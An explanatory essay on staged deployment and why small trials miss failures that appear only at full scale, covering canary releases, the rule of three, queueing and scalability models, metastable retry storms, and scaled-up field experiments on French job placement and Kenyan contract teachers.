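# Staged deployment as a test for failures that appear only at full scale

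## What staged deployment is, and which failures it looks for

During early deployment, Waymo set its driverless taxis to request confirmation from remote staff at some traffic lights that had lost power. The precaution worked in smaller power cuts, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But when a blackout hit nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025, the fleet's requests spiked, and the resulting backlog left some cars waiting in streets that were already jammed.

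Staged deployment means releasing a system to a limited group of users, machines or places first, then widening access in steps. Large internet companies do this with almost every change. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, reported that LinkedIn ran over 5,000 experiments a year and that a new feature reached all users in an average of four steps of about six days each. Operators of driverless cars add vehicles and districts gradually, and AI developers often give a new model to a few customers before the rest. The meaning of "staged release" in AI has shifted since 2019.

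Staged deployment is plainly prudent. It is less clear how well it finds failures that appear only at full scale, or what a small trial without failures implies about the full-sized system. Both depend on how the operators run the trial, what they want from it and what kind of failure they fear.

### The forms it takes

A canary is the small part of a live service that receives a change first, while engineers compare it with the rest. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's handbook for engineers who keep services running, calls the unchanged remainder the control and treats the comparison as an experiment. The canary and control are rarely separate, though, since they may share databases, networks and storage. A bad canary can therefore damage the control as well, and if both get worse together, the comparison won't show the problem. For this reason, Google advises engineers to check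 absolute targets too, such as the share of requests that succeed.

A pilot is a time-limited trial of a whole system with real users at less than the intended scale, such as running a new ticketing system in one railway station. A dress rehearsal tests the whole system at or near full size before the public depends on it. For example, an airport may ask thousands of volunteers to check in and collect luggage at an unopened terminal. A rehearsal comes closest to the real number of users, but volunteers following a script don't behave like travellers who are about to miss a flight.

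Replay means running a new version on recorded inputs, without users seeing the result. Google describes a live variant in which engineers copy requests as they arrive, send them to both the old and the new version, and discard the new version's answers. These requests are as realistic as possible, but if the two versions share a cache (a store of recent answers), the duplicates make the cache look more effective than it is. Replay also leaves out every reaction to the new version's output, such as users pressing a button again when an answer is slow.

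In AI, internal deployment means using a model inside the company that built it, before or without releasing it outside. The users there know the product well and mostly want it to succeed, so they are quick to report faults but are not representative of other users.

### Three purposes

Staged deployment is meant to limit harm, find faults, and measure how the system will behave at full scale. People often speak as if a trial that does one of these has done all three.

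Staged deployment limits harm by sending only a small share of traffic to the new version at first. In Google's example, a defective version fails 20% of its requests, so the overall error rate is 1% if it serves 5% of traffic, compared with 20% if it serves all traffic. Google notes that this calculation assumes uniform load. The protection works even when nobody understands the defect, provided that someone notices the problem and withdraws the version.

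Limiting exposure to a new version protects users but also provides less evidence of faults. An overall error rate of 1% may be indistinguishable from the service's usual errors, and the defect becomes obvious only when engineers compare the figures by version. Group size matters more for subtler effects. When a share q of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), which is smallest at q = 50%. At 5%, the variance is about five times as large. Xu and colleagues therefore tell teams to use the early steps to contain risk, without waiting for statistical significance, and to measure effects at 50%.

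Even at 50%, the test compares two versions running side by side. It estimates which version is better for users, but doesn't show whether the new version's servers can handle all users at once. Where that is in doubt, Xu and colleagues add further steps, for example at 75%, which last a day or less but usually include the busiest hours.

Sending a release only 1% of traffic limits the harm it can do to users, but also keeps full load off the system. The absence of harm at 1% is therefore no evidence about how the release will behave at 100%.

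### Five kinds of failure

Whether a small trial should reveal a failure depends mostly on what it takes to produce one.

*Faults in every unit* show up wherever the system runs. A phone update that silences the microphone, for example, does so on every phone that installs it. A small trial should catch these faults, often within minutes.

*Rare faults* also occur in single units, but only with an unusual input or coincidence. For example, a lift's door sensor might misread one trip in 50,000. Installing a thousand of these lifts in a city doesn't make each one less reliable, but someone encounters the fault sooner. A trial of 1,000 trips has a 2% chance of revealing the fault, and a trial of 150,000 trips has a 95% chance. A small trial can therefore find rare faults only if it runs long enough, which for the rarest faults may be longer than anyone will wait.

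*Load-dependent failures* occur only when load, the work arriving per unit of time, nears or exceeds the capacity of some part of the system. A café with one till can handle twenty customers an hour calmly, but with the same staff it has a queue out of the door at sixty. *Understanding and Detecting Scalability Faults in Large-Scale Distributed Systems* (Zhu, Ayinmode and colleagues, 2026) describes a software equivalent in HDFS, a file system that spreads data over many machines. One component opened a new network connection for every request and left idle connections open for ten seconds. Ten requests a second would keep roughly 100 connections open, which is harmless, but a thousand a second would keep 10,000 open, and at some such point the operating system cannot open any more.

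Zhu and colleagues searched more than 199,000 issue reports from ten widely used systems and identified 444 faults that stay hidden at small scale. Of these, 154 depended on load, 176 on the amount of stored data, 98 on the number of machines and 16 on how many parts failed at once. In one case, a cluster manager ran out of memory while writing a log entry about machines leaving the cluster, because 2,000 or more were leaving at once. Because the researchers searched specifically for such faults, their count doesn't show how common these are among all software faults. Load is only one of the things that grow with scale, so a trial at full load with a nearly empty database would still miss the faults that depend on stored data.

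A canary can find some load-dependent failures. Google advises that the canary's share of traffic should match its share of machines, so that each canary machine carries about the same load as it would after a full release. If the new version overloads a single machine at the busiest hour, a canary running at that hour should reveal it, but one running at a quiet hour probably won't, as Google also warns. A canary cannot reproduce the full release's load on something that all the machines share, such as a database. If each request on the new version makes twice as many database queries, a canary with 5% of traffic raises the database's load by 5%, while the full release doubles it.

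*Coordination failures* happen when many units that each work correctly alone act at once. A navigation app that sends one driver down a quiet side street saves that driver five minutes. If it sends a thousand drivers the same way, they block the street, even though the roads could have carried them all if they had spread out. Testing more cars one at a time would not reveal the problem, because no single car is at fault. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) observed that some robotaxis were blocking others during the San Francisco blackout, so staff might have to free particular cars first. A real incident can belong to two kinds at once. In the blackout, many cars sent requests for help at the same time, and the queue for those requests ran out of capacity.

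The last kind is *failures that arise because users or adversaries adapt*. For example, a shop tests a discount code on fifty regular customers, who use it once each, but after the launch somebody works out how to use it repeatedly and posts the method online. These failures can also happen without malice. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) points out that many apparent failures involve a system that works properly but serves a different notion of success from its users', and that these mismatches often appear only once untrained people have the system. A pilot with ordinary users can catch many of these mismatches, particularly with the close early monitoring the paper recommends. It is less likely to catch attacks, because a system with fifty users gives determined attackers little reason to try.

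### What a clean trial proves: the rule of three

When testing finds no failures, a standard rule estimates how high the rate of a rare fault could still be. If n independent trials produce no failures, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations.

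If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which n successes in a row would happen only one time in twenty. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If a pilot runs 100,000 sessions without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a finished service handling ten million sessions a day would have about 300 failures a day.

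Where the tolerable rate is very low, the rule requires a very large amount of testing. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, cite a calculation that a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than the average American driver, who is involved in about one death per 100 million miles. Aviation has the same problem. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) compares perhaps 1,000 test flights before certification with 100 million or more flights over the life of an aircraft type. It suggests requiring confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, and then using those months as evidence for the next six.

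Bishop and colleagues formalized this idea mathematically, giving probably the best statistical case for staged deployment. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before operation begins, that a vehicle has no dangerous design fault. Then any period of operation without mishap supports about 94% confidence that five times as much further operation will also be free of mishaps. For a fleet of constant size, a year without mishap supports this confidence for the next five years. For a fleet that grows by the same number of vehicles each month, it does so for only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, years, because a larger fleet drives the same number of miles sooner. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that much of this confidence comes from the assessor's initial 90%, and that predictions further ahead depend more on what people believed before the trial.

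Bishop and colleagues' calculation and the rule of three both assume that trials are independent and have the same probability of failure. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable for many fleets that do limited jobs in protected places, such as trucks in a mine, but for far fewer cases among cars sold to the public. In their formulas, a growing fleet accumulates miles faster, but the probability of a mishap per mile stays the same.

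Load-dependent failures violate both assumptions, including the assumption that the failure rate is constant. Suppose a booking site almost never fails below 80% utilisation but often fails above 90%. A pilot of 100,000 sessions without a failure at 20% utilisation puts an upper limit on the failure rate at that utilisation. Another million such sessions would tighten that limit but provide no information about the failure rate at 90% utilisation. The rule depends only on the number of sessions, not on how many arrive together, so 1,000 sessions a day for 100 days gives the same limit as 100,000 sessions in a single hour.

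Independence breaks down because an overloaded server tends to fail everyone who is using it, and the failures arrive in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined how much this can matter, using a model with two quantities: x, the long-run probability of failure per test, and λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. The chance of n tests without failure is then

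(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n − 1).

When λ equals x, the tests are independent and the expression reduces to (1 − x)^n. When λ is 1, it reduces to 1 − x, so n clean tests provide no more evidence than one. With a true failure rate of 1%, 300 independent tests all come out clean about 5% of the time, as the rule of three implies. If nine failures in ten are followed by another (λ = 0.9), the same 300 tests all come out clean about 73% of the time, and it takes nearly 3,000 tests to bring that down to 5%. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

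For overload, it makes sense to count each busy period as one trial. If the booking site's 100,000 sessions came over ten days, with one peak each evening, the pilot tested the peak ten times. If all ten evenings went well, the 95% upper limit on the chance that an evening goes wrong is 26% (the 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few trials). This limit applies only to evenings as busy as those in the pilot.

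Dependence between trials doesn't always invalidate the conclusion. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, call independence "only approximate, at best" for successive decisions by a car's safety monitor, but they start from it and recommend checking how much the result depends on it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that assuming independence sometimes makes almost no difference to the result and sometimes makes far too much difference to ignore. An assessor who suspects clustering can at least allow for it by assuming a higher λ. A failure rate that changes with load is harder to allow for, because Salako and Zhao's model still holds x fixed during and after the trial. To estimate the failure rate at 90% utilisation from the rate at 20%, the assessor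 needs some account of how the system behaves as load increases.

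## Why some failures appear only near full load: mathematical models

### Waiting in a single queue

The simplest account of this kind comes from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Its basic model, M/M/1, has one queue and one server, which could be a computer, a shop assistant or a remote operator answering robotaxis' requests for help. Requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second (no relation to the λ that measured clustering above). The server can handle an average of μ per second, and the time each request takes also varies at random. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the mean time that a request spends in the system, including both waiting and service, is

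1/(μ − λ).

A server that can handle 100 requests a second takes an average of 10 milliseconds to process each one. At 50% utilisation, the mean time in the system is 20 milliseconds. At 90% it is 100 milliseconds, and at 99% it is 1 second. Random arrivals sometimes bunch together, and the server has only its spare capacity to clear the backlog. Going from 90% to 99% utilisation cuts that spare capacity from ten requests a second to one, so the mean time is ten times as long.

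Almost none of this is visible at low utilisation. The mean time is 10.5 milliseconds at 5% utilisation and 11.1 milliseconds at 10%. An engineer who extrapolated linearly from these two points would expect about 21 milliseconds at 95%, but the formula gives 200 milliseconds.

An engineer who knows that the system behaves like an M/M/1 queue can avoid this mistake. One measurement at any load is enough to work out μ, and the formula then gives the mean time at every other load, including the load at full scale. But this prediction depends on the formula, which the pilot barely tests because hardly anyone has to wait at 5% utilisation. If customers of the full service arrive in bursts, for example when concert tickets go on sale, waits near full load will be longer than the formula predicts.

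### When adding machines lowers throughput

M/M/1 treats capacity as fixed. In a system with many machines, capacity depends on how well they work together, and doubling the machines rarely doubles the work they do. Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, described this with a formula that he called the Universal Scalability Law. If one machine does one unit of work per second, N machines do

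C(N) = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1)).

The term with α represents contention, which occurs when machines have to take turns, for example to update the same record. The term with β represents the work of coordination, such as keeping every machine's copy of the data consistent. This term grows with the number of pairs of machines, so it is tiny in a small system but dominates in a large one.

If β is zero, throughput levels off at 1/α but never falls. If β is above zero, throughput peaks at N = √((1 − α)/β), and each machine added after that reduces it.

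Suppose α is 0.03 and β is 0.0001. Throughput peaks at about 98 machines, which do the work of 20. Two hundred machines do the work of 18, and 400 do the work of 14. A pilot with five machines would do the work of 4.46. With no coordination cost (β = 0), the same five machines would do only 0.2% more, which ordinary variation in measurements could easily hide. At 400 machines, removing the coordination cost would more than double the work done.

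Engineers use the law by measuring throughput at several sizes and fitting α and β to the results, so the largest test has to be big enough for the throughput curve to bend. The law describes a gradual decline, so it won't predict a sudden failure like the one Zhu and colleagues described, in which a cluster manager ran out of memory when 2,000 machines left at once.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

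An M/M/1 queue recovers from overload once the extra requests stop. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* that when the arrival rate λ is below the service rate μ, a full queue empties in time proportional to its length. For example, a server that can handle 10 requests a second and receives 9.5 would clear a backlog of 100 in about 200 seconds.

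Some real overloads don't end this way. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, gave the name "metastable" to failures in which a system stays overloaded after the original cause has gone. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, extended their model, which has three states:

- In the *stable* state, load is low enough that the system recovers from any temporary overload.
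- In the *vulnerable* state, the system handles its normal load without trouble, but a temporary overload can push it into failure.
- In the *failed* state, the system stays overloaded and completes very little useful work, even at a load it used to handle.

A trigger moves the system from vulnerable to failed. It can be a burst of traffic or a loss of capacity, such as a power cut or an inefficient software update. A sustaining effect then keeps the system in the failed state through a feedback loop in which overload creates more work, reduces capacity further, or both.

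Bronson and colleagues regard the loop as the root cause, because many different triggers can start the same loop. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), agrees, but he complains in *Metastability and Distributed Systems* that their paper overstates its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew about such failures.

Huang and colleagues also worked out when a system is certain to recover. Let C be its normal capacity, L its normal load, and w the largest factor by which the feedback can worsen the ratio of load to capacity. If

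L < C/w,

the system always recovers once the trigger is gone. If clients retry a failed request at most twice, each request can become three, so w is 3 and the system is safe below a third of its capacity. If clients retry without limit, there is no safe load.

With w at 3, a pilot at 20% utilisation is in the stable state, while the full service at 70% is in the vulnerable one. The pilot could recover from a power cut and a burst of traffic, and operators would still not know what the same events would do to the full service. Error rates don't distinguish the two states either, because a vulnerable system works normally until something triggers the failure.

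Operators often knowingly run their systems in the vulnerable state. Huang and colleagues say operators choose it because it is much more efficient than paying for idle capacity. Charapko (2024) writes in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* that avoiding the vulnerable state is sometimes impossible.

### A retry storm, step by step

In a retry storm, clients create the feedback by resending requests when answers are late. Alvaro and colleagues simulate a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Each client waits nine seconds for an answer and retries up to three times.

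1. For 200 seconds, clients send 20 requests a second. The server still completes only 10, so the queue grows.
2. Once about 90 requests are waiting, a new one has to wait about nine seconds. Its client gives up and sends it again, but the old copy stays in the queue.
3. The server works through the old copies, although nobody is waiting for their answers. This delays newer requests, which time out as well.
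4. The burst ends, and clients go back to making 9.5 new requests a second. But if every request times out and its client uses all three retries, the server receives up to 38 requests a second, almost four times what it can handle.

In the simulation, the queue was still full 600 seconds after the burst ended. Brooker notes that in this kind of failure, the server completes plenty of work, but none of it is useful. An operator can break the loop by turning some requests away. When Alvaro and colleagues limited arrivals to 8 a second, the simulated queue cleared quickly.

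A temporary overload can keep a server from recovering even if it normally runs at half its capacity. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second but normally received only 5. Its clients waited five seconds and retried up to five times. After ten minutes at 15 requests a second, the load returned to 5, but the server did not recover in the remaining half hour of the simulation.

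In that simulation, the queue could hold 150 requests. When the researchers reduced the limit to 35, the server recovered from the same burst. A server that handles 10 requests a second clears a queue of 35 in about 3.5 seconds, before clients give up, but takes about 15 seconds to clear a queue of 150. At low load the two limits would perform the same, because neither queue would fill.

Huang and colleagues produced a retry storm in a real database, MongoDB, running on three servers at about 6,200 requests a second. They cut the main server's processing power by 80% for ten seconds, and the system did not recover during the 500-second experiment. Clients attempted around 20,000 requests a second, of which only about 600 succeeded.

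Small changes prevented the failure. The database recovered when the researchers took away 78% of the processing power instead of 80%, and when the 80% cut lasted nine seconds instead of ten. It also recovered from the full ten-second cut when the normal load was about 30% lower. An engineer who ran only one of these milder tests would have seen the database slow briefly and then recover completely, and might reasonably have concluded that the system was robust.

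Retries can also mislead engineers who compare a canary with the rest of the service. Brooker points out that adding retries lowers the everyday error rate, because many errors are brief and a second attempt succeeds. But the same change can turn a small outage into a retry storm. A canary with more retries would therefore probably look better than the old version until the first serious overload.

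### The share of users and the load on each part

A cache creates a similar danger. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache answers 90% of requests, only one in ten reaches the database, so the service can handle 3,000 a second.

Suppose a company pilots this service with 5% of the intended traffic, or 150 requests a second. Normally, 15 of these reach the database. If the cache fails, all 150 do, which is half of what the database can handle, so users might notice slower answers but nothing worse. At full traffic, losing the cache sends 3,000 requests a second to the database, ten times its capacity.

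The database then can't recover by itself. The application stores an answer in the cache only after receiving it from the database, and most requests time out before that happens. The cache stays nearly empty, so requests keep going to the database.

Below 10% of traffic, the load is less than 300 requests a second, which the database can handle without a cache. This failure therefore cannot occur in the pilot, however long it runs. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they built such a service and deleted items from its cache. At low request rates, the service recovered even after they had emptied the cache. As they raised the rate, smaller and smaller cache losses were enough to cause a failure that lasted at least an hour.

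The 10% threshold applies only if the pilot has a full-sized database to itself. Failure depends on the database's utilisation, which can be high even with few users. If the company gives the pilot a database one-twentieth the size, that database can handle 15 requests a second but receives 150 if the cache is lost. This is ten times its capacity, the same ratio as in the full service.

A canary in a live service is different because the old version still handles the other 95% of traffic. Suppose the canary has its own cache but shares the database. The old version sends 285 requests a second to the database (10% of its 2,850). If the canary's cache fails, the canary sends another 150, and the total of 435 can overload the database for everyone, even though the canary serves only 5% of users.

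| Arrangement | Database capacity (requests per second) | Requests reaching the database if the cache fails | Load relative to capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot at 5%, full-sized database | 300 | 150 | 0.5 times |
| Pilot at 5%, database one-twentieth the size | 15 | 150 | 10 times |
| Canary at 5% with its own cache, shared database | 300 | 435 | 1.45 times |
| Full service | 300 | 3,000 | 10 times |

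So the share of users in a trial, such as 5%, is a poor measure of how hard the trial tests any particular part. A canary gives its own servers a normal load and usually adds little to shared parts, but one failure can change that, as the third row shows. Google's warning about quiet hours also applies to full releases. Huang and colleagues describe an update to Microsoft's Azure cloud that reduced capacity and went out before a holiday weekend, when light traffic may have hidden the problem.

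Scaling everything down in proportion keeps every part at its normal utilisation while putting few users at risk. This works for the cache failure, which depends on the ratio of load to capacity, but not for the coordination costs in Gunther's law, which depend on the number of machines. A one-twentieth copy of a 100-machine system has only five machines to coordinate, however busy they are.

The event that triggers the failure must also happen during the trial. If a cache fails once a year on average, a rollout in four steps of six days, like the average one at LinkedIn, has only about a 6% chance of including a cache failure. Engineers can instead switch the cache off during the trial. In the pilot with a full-sized database, doing this at 15% of traffic would send 450 requests a second to a database that can handle 300. This would reveal the problem while 85% of the intended users were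 still unaffected.

### How common metastable failures are

To find out how often such failures happen in practice, Huang and colleagues read public incident reports from large cloud providers and smaller companies, over 600 of them according to the slides for their talk (USENIX, 2022). They looked for a temporary trigger, a feedback loop that amplified the problem, and the remedies that usually end such failures.

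"Metastable Failures in the Wild" counts 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Its table of public incidents lists 21, and the remaining one appears to be a failure at Twitter that the researchers studied from inside the company. The paper also reports that metastable failures caused at least 4 of the 15 major outages at AWS in the previous decade.

About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, including faulty updates and unnoticed bugs. About 35% of the incidents involved a load spike, and 45% had more than one trigger. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. In over 55% of cases, engineers reduced the load directly (load shedding), for example by dropping requests. Among the incidents with a reported duration, 35% lasted between four and ten hours, and the longest lasted just over three days.

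The AWS figure is probably the most useful because it gives metastable failures as a share of a larger set of outages. It suggests that they are a substantial share of the worst outages at a very large company, though 15 outages are too few for a precise estimate. The other percentages describe only incidents that companies chose to publish and that the researchers recognised as metastable, often from reports with little detail. The load-shedding figure needs particular caution because the researchers treated heavy load shedding as one sign of a metastable failure, so they were likely to find it in many of their cases.

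The survey also suggests that poor capacity planning does not fully explain these failures. A company can have enough servers for its normal load, deploy a faulty update, withdraw the update within minutes and still have an outage for hours. Withdrawing a bad version is the main protection that staged deployment offers, but it may come too late to stop a metastable failure.

In the Twitter case, a test did find the problem. Engineers ran a peak load test on a busy day, on a mature service that already had regular stress tests. As requests queued, they took up more memory, so the computers spent more time on garbage collection, the automatic clearing of memory that programs no longer need. This slowed the processing of requests, which made the queue longer.

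The engineers reduced the load to its level before the test, but the share of successful requests kept falling and recovered only after they restarted the service. Monitoring had alerted them early, and the researchers say the incident was far from becoming an outage. Finding this failure required deliberately increasing the load on the live service, with people ready to intervene.

### What the formal models can predict

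Load tests like this are expensive, so engineers cannot try every combination of queue length, timeout and retry limit. Researchers, several of them at AWS, have been building mathematical models that narrow down which combinations to test.

Isaacs and colleagues begin with a Markov chain, a model in which a system moves at random between states with known probabilities. Each state consists of the queue length and the number of requests waiting for a retry. The model gives the most likely direction of change from each state. In a healthy region, both numbers tend to fall towards zero. In the example of the server at half load, the direction changed at a queue of about 40 with at least 30 requests waiting for a retry. Beyond that point, both numbers tended to stay high.

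Drawing this map takes milliseconds, so an engineer can compare thousands of configurations. The engineer then checks the interesting ones in a simulation that follows individual requests, then in an emulator that runs on real cloud machines but does no actual work, and then in a stress test of the real service. In the example, the model predicted that the server would probably stay stuck with a queue limit of 150 and recover with a limit of 35, and the simulation confirmed both predictions. The emulator also reproduced the failure at 150, although the share of retries among its requests was 20% higher than in the simulation.

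Alvaro and colleagues' model can also estimate how long recovery will take. For the server at 95% utilisation, expected recovery time increased sharply once the queue limit passed about 75. To get good estimates, the researchers first had to adjust the model to match short simulations, in this example by changing the timeout from 9 seconds to 10.54. They report that models with three servers or fewer reproduce many of the problems they have studied at AWS, and that they can now find and reproduce such problems within hours instead of weeks. This is the researchers' own account of their tool, and they don't report how many failures it missed.

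Another approach is to look for the structure that makes such failures possible. In *Modeling Metastability*, Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues (2025) represent a system as a set of queues through which units of work move in rounds. In one example, the server handles three requests a round, and requests start to time out when more than four are waiting. A burst of eight requests causes a few retries, and then the queue clears. After a burst of ten, three retries replace the three requests the server completes each round, so the queue never empties, even if no user sends another request.

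They prove that, in their model, a metastable failure requires a feedback cycle, in which the length of some queue depends on its own earlier length. Such a cycle doesn't always cause a failure, since an ordinary queue has one and still recovers. They therefore also provide a procedure for finding the dangerous states, which runs two copies of the system on the same inputs, one starting empty and one starting after a burst, and searches for inputs that keep the two copies' outputs different forever. The number of states to search is the product of the number of possible lengths of each queue, so it grows very quickly with the size of the system.

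*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces these failures to parts that each recover well alone but disturb one another when connected. In a retry storm, the client tries to recover by resending its request, which prevents the server from recovering. A retry storm is therefore a coordination failure as well as a load-dependent one, so testing the client and the server separately would find nothing wrong with either.

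Engineers usually respond to a retry storm by reducing the load, but the paper argues that a server can avoid the failure altogether by handling new requests before retries. The paper also covers failures that don't look like overload. On a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, the number of active servers kept swinging up and down. The researchers designed a new manager for these servers and proved that it would settle down after any disturbance within a specified range.

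All this work depends on an accurate description of the real system. The Markov chain uses average rates and simplified distributions, and Isaacs and colleagues acknowledge that its numerical predictions can differ considerably from simulation results. They have so far simulated at most three interdependent services. They also say that the modelling has little practical value to a service's operators until a stress test confirms it.

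A small trial can supply some of the numbers the models need, such as how long requests take and how clients behave when an answer is late. But it measures them at low load, and some of them change as load rises. At Twitter, for example, each request took longer because the queue was long. A model would have to include memory use and garbage collection to predict that failure, and Isaacs and colleagues say these can be arbitrarily complex to model.

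## Experiments that vary how many people or machines are exposed

Researchers do not need an accurate model of a system if they expose different shares of a population in different places and compare the results. Economists have used this design to study social programmes, where the scarce resource may be jobs instead of server capacity. Internet companies collect similar data whenever they release a feature in steps.

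### What an ordinary comparison misses

An ordinary experiment compares people who received a treatment with people who did not, on the assumption that treating one person doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. When treating one person does affect others, statisticians call the effect interference.

Suppose a town has 100 jobseekers and 40 vacancies. A charity coaches 50 people, and 25 of them find work. The other 50 fill the remaining 15 vacancies. The success rates are 50% and 30%, so coaching seems to raise a person's chances by 20 percentage points. But 40 people found work in total, as many as would have without the charity. If it coached all 100, 40% would find work, the same as if it coached nobody.

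Interference can also hide benefits and harms. Vaccinated people are less likely to infect their unvaccinated neighbours, so comparing the two groups understates what vaccinating everyone would achieve. Similarly, if a canary slows a database that it shares with the control, the control slows too, and comparing them can miss the harm.

To measure interference, researchers need some areas where nobody is treated. In a randomised-share design, they randomly assign each area a share of people to treat, such as 0%, 50% or 100%, and then randomly choose who in the area is treated. They can then estimate how much the treatment of others affects untreated people by comparing those in partly treated areas with people in the 0% areas. Comparing treated people with people in the 0% areas shows the combined effect of their own treatment and other people's.

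### Job-placement help in France

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) uses this design to study a French programme for unemployed graduates under 30. Private agencies gave each participant a dedicated adviser, and the government paid an agency in full only if the participant found a lasting job and was still employed six months later.

The researchers sorted 235 local labour markets into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned one area to each of five shares: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. They then offered the programme to that share of the eligible jobseekers in the area. About 35% of those who received an offer enrolled.

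The main results cover 11,806 people who did not report having a job when the researchers assigned them. After eight months, the differences in employment, in percentage points, were:

| Comparison | Fixed-term contract of six months or more | Any stable job |
|---|---|---|
| People offered help, compared with others in the same areas | +2.3 | +2.5 |
| People not offered help in areas with the programme, compared with areas without it | −1.3 | −2.1 |
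| People offered help, compared with areas without the programme | +1.0 | +0.4 |

An ordinary trial would have produced only the first row. The other two suggest that much of the apparent benefit came from making other jobseekers worse off, though the evidence for this is fairly weak in the full sample. The loss of 2.1 points is significant only at the 10% level, and the loss of 1.3 points and the net gains in the last row are not significant. J-PAL's *job placement and displacement* (2013), a summary from a research network that promotes randomised trials, adds that the programme did not raise employment in the long term.

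If jobseekers were displacing one another, the losses should have grown with the share of people offered help. Crépon and colleagues could not detect such a trend, which they say may reflect a lack of statistical power. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young jobseekers on average, so raising the share offered help from 25% to 75% extended the offer to only another 9.5% of young jobseekers. With 35% enrolment, even areas where every eligible graduate was offered help were helping only about 7% of their young jobseekers, far short of full exposure of the labour market.

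Crépon and colleagues found significant displacement in depressed areas during the recession that began in 2008, where unemployment was 11.0%, and none in the rest of the sample, where it was 8.2%. This fits their model of job search. If employers create new jobs as people get better at searching, nobody has to lose, but if the number of jobs is fixed, each person who gains a job takes it from someone else. A trial in a prosperous area could therefore have found no displacement and wrongly suggested that there would be none in a recession.

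The displacement was also significant for men but not for women. The researchers did not expect this difference and have no solid explanation for it, so it may be partly due to chance.

The design works only if effects stay within each area. Crépon and colleagues considered this assumption reasonable because only 17% of eligible young people who found a job had to move for it. Effects that crossed between areas would have made the measured displacement too small, because they would have harmed the untouched areas too.

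### Contract teachers in Kenya

In small trials in several countries, pupils had learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short contracts, which the schools could decline to renew if a teacher performed badly. In 2009 the Kenyan government announced a national programme of this kind. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) tested whether the idea would still work when the government ran it, in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*.

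A 17-month trial randomly divided 192 state primary schools into three groups of 64. Each school in the first group hired a contract teacher under a programme run by the charity World Vision, each in the second did so under the Ministry of Education, and those in the third received no extra teacher. Compared with schools that received no extra teacher, test scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations in World Vision's schools and by 0.02, effectively nothing, in the ministry's schools.

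This gap depends on an adjustment for pupils' scores before the trial, which were somewhat higher in the ministry's schools, apparently by chance. Without the adjustment, the effects are 0.15 and 0.12, and the difference between them is far from statistically significant. Bold and colleagues give good reasons for adjusting, but the finding is less secure than it looks from the headline figures.

The experiment randomised who ran the programme, and both operators had the same number of schools. The gap therefore shows the effect of changing the operator. The French experiment measured an effect of scale because it randomised the share of people exposed. Some of the Kenyan differences were administrative. Teachers waited an average of three months for late salaries under the ministry and two months under World Vision, and the ministry's schools were less likely to receive a monitoring visit.

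Large-scale hiring did affect the Kenyan trial in another way. In October 2010, four months after the trial's teachers started work, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country, nearly one per school. The national teachers' union sued and organised a strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to make all 18,000 permanent. The deal didn't cover the trial's teachers, but 38% of those working under the ministry felt that the union had represented their interests, compared with 15% of those under World Vision. Teachers who expect a permanent post have less reason to worry about whether a short contract will be renewed.

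In the ministry's group, test scores improved less at schools where the trial's teacher had contact with the union, or where one of the 18,000 also worked. World Vision's schools showed no such pattern. From these comparisons, Bold and colleagues estimate that the political backlash accounts for about half the gap between the two operators. They call this evidence suggestive. They did not randomise contact with the union, and the estimates come from about 100 observations and are significant only at the 10% level.

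If the estimate is right, varying the share of schools by district would probably have missed the problem, because a dispute between the national union and the ministry could affect teachers in every district, including those with few contract teachers. The researchers could see the backlash only because the national expansion began before their trial finished.

The government also expanded a different programme from the one that had worked best in the trial. Bold and colleagues had tested eight variants in the ministry's schools, and the best combined higher pay and central hiring with training for the parents and staff who oversaw the teacher. The national programme left out the training. The variant closest to it had the worst results of the eight, although the best and worst variants were each tested in only four schools.

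### Detecting interference during a rollout

A/B tests are randomised comparisons between two versions of a product. A company that releases a feature to 10% of users, then 25%, then 50% has already varied the share exposed. Han, Li and colleagues (2022) write in *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* that companies often analyse only the most statistically powerful step.

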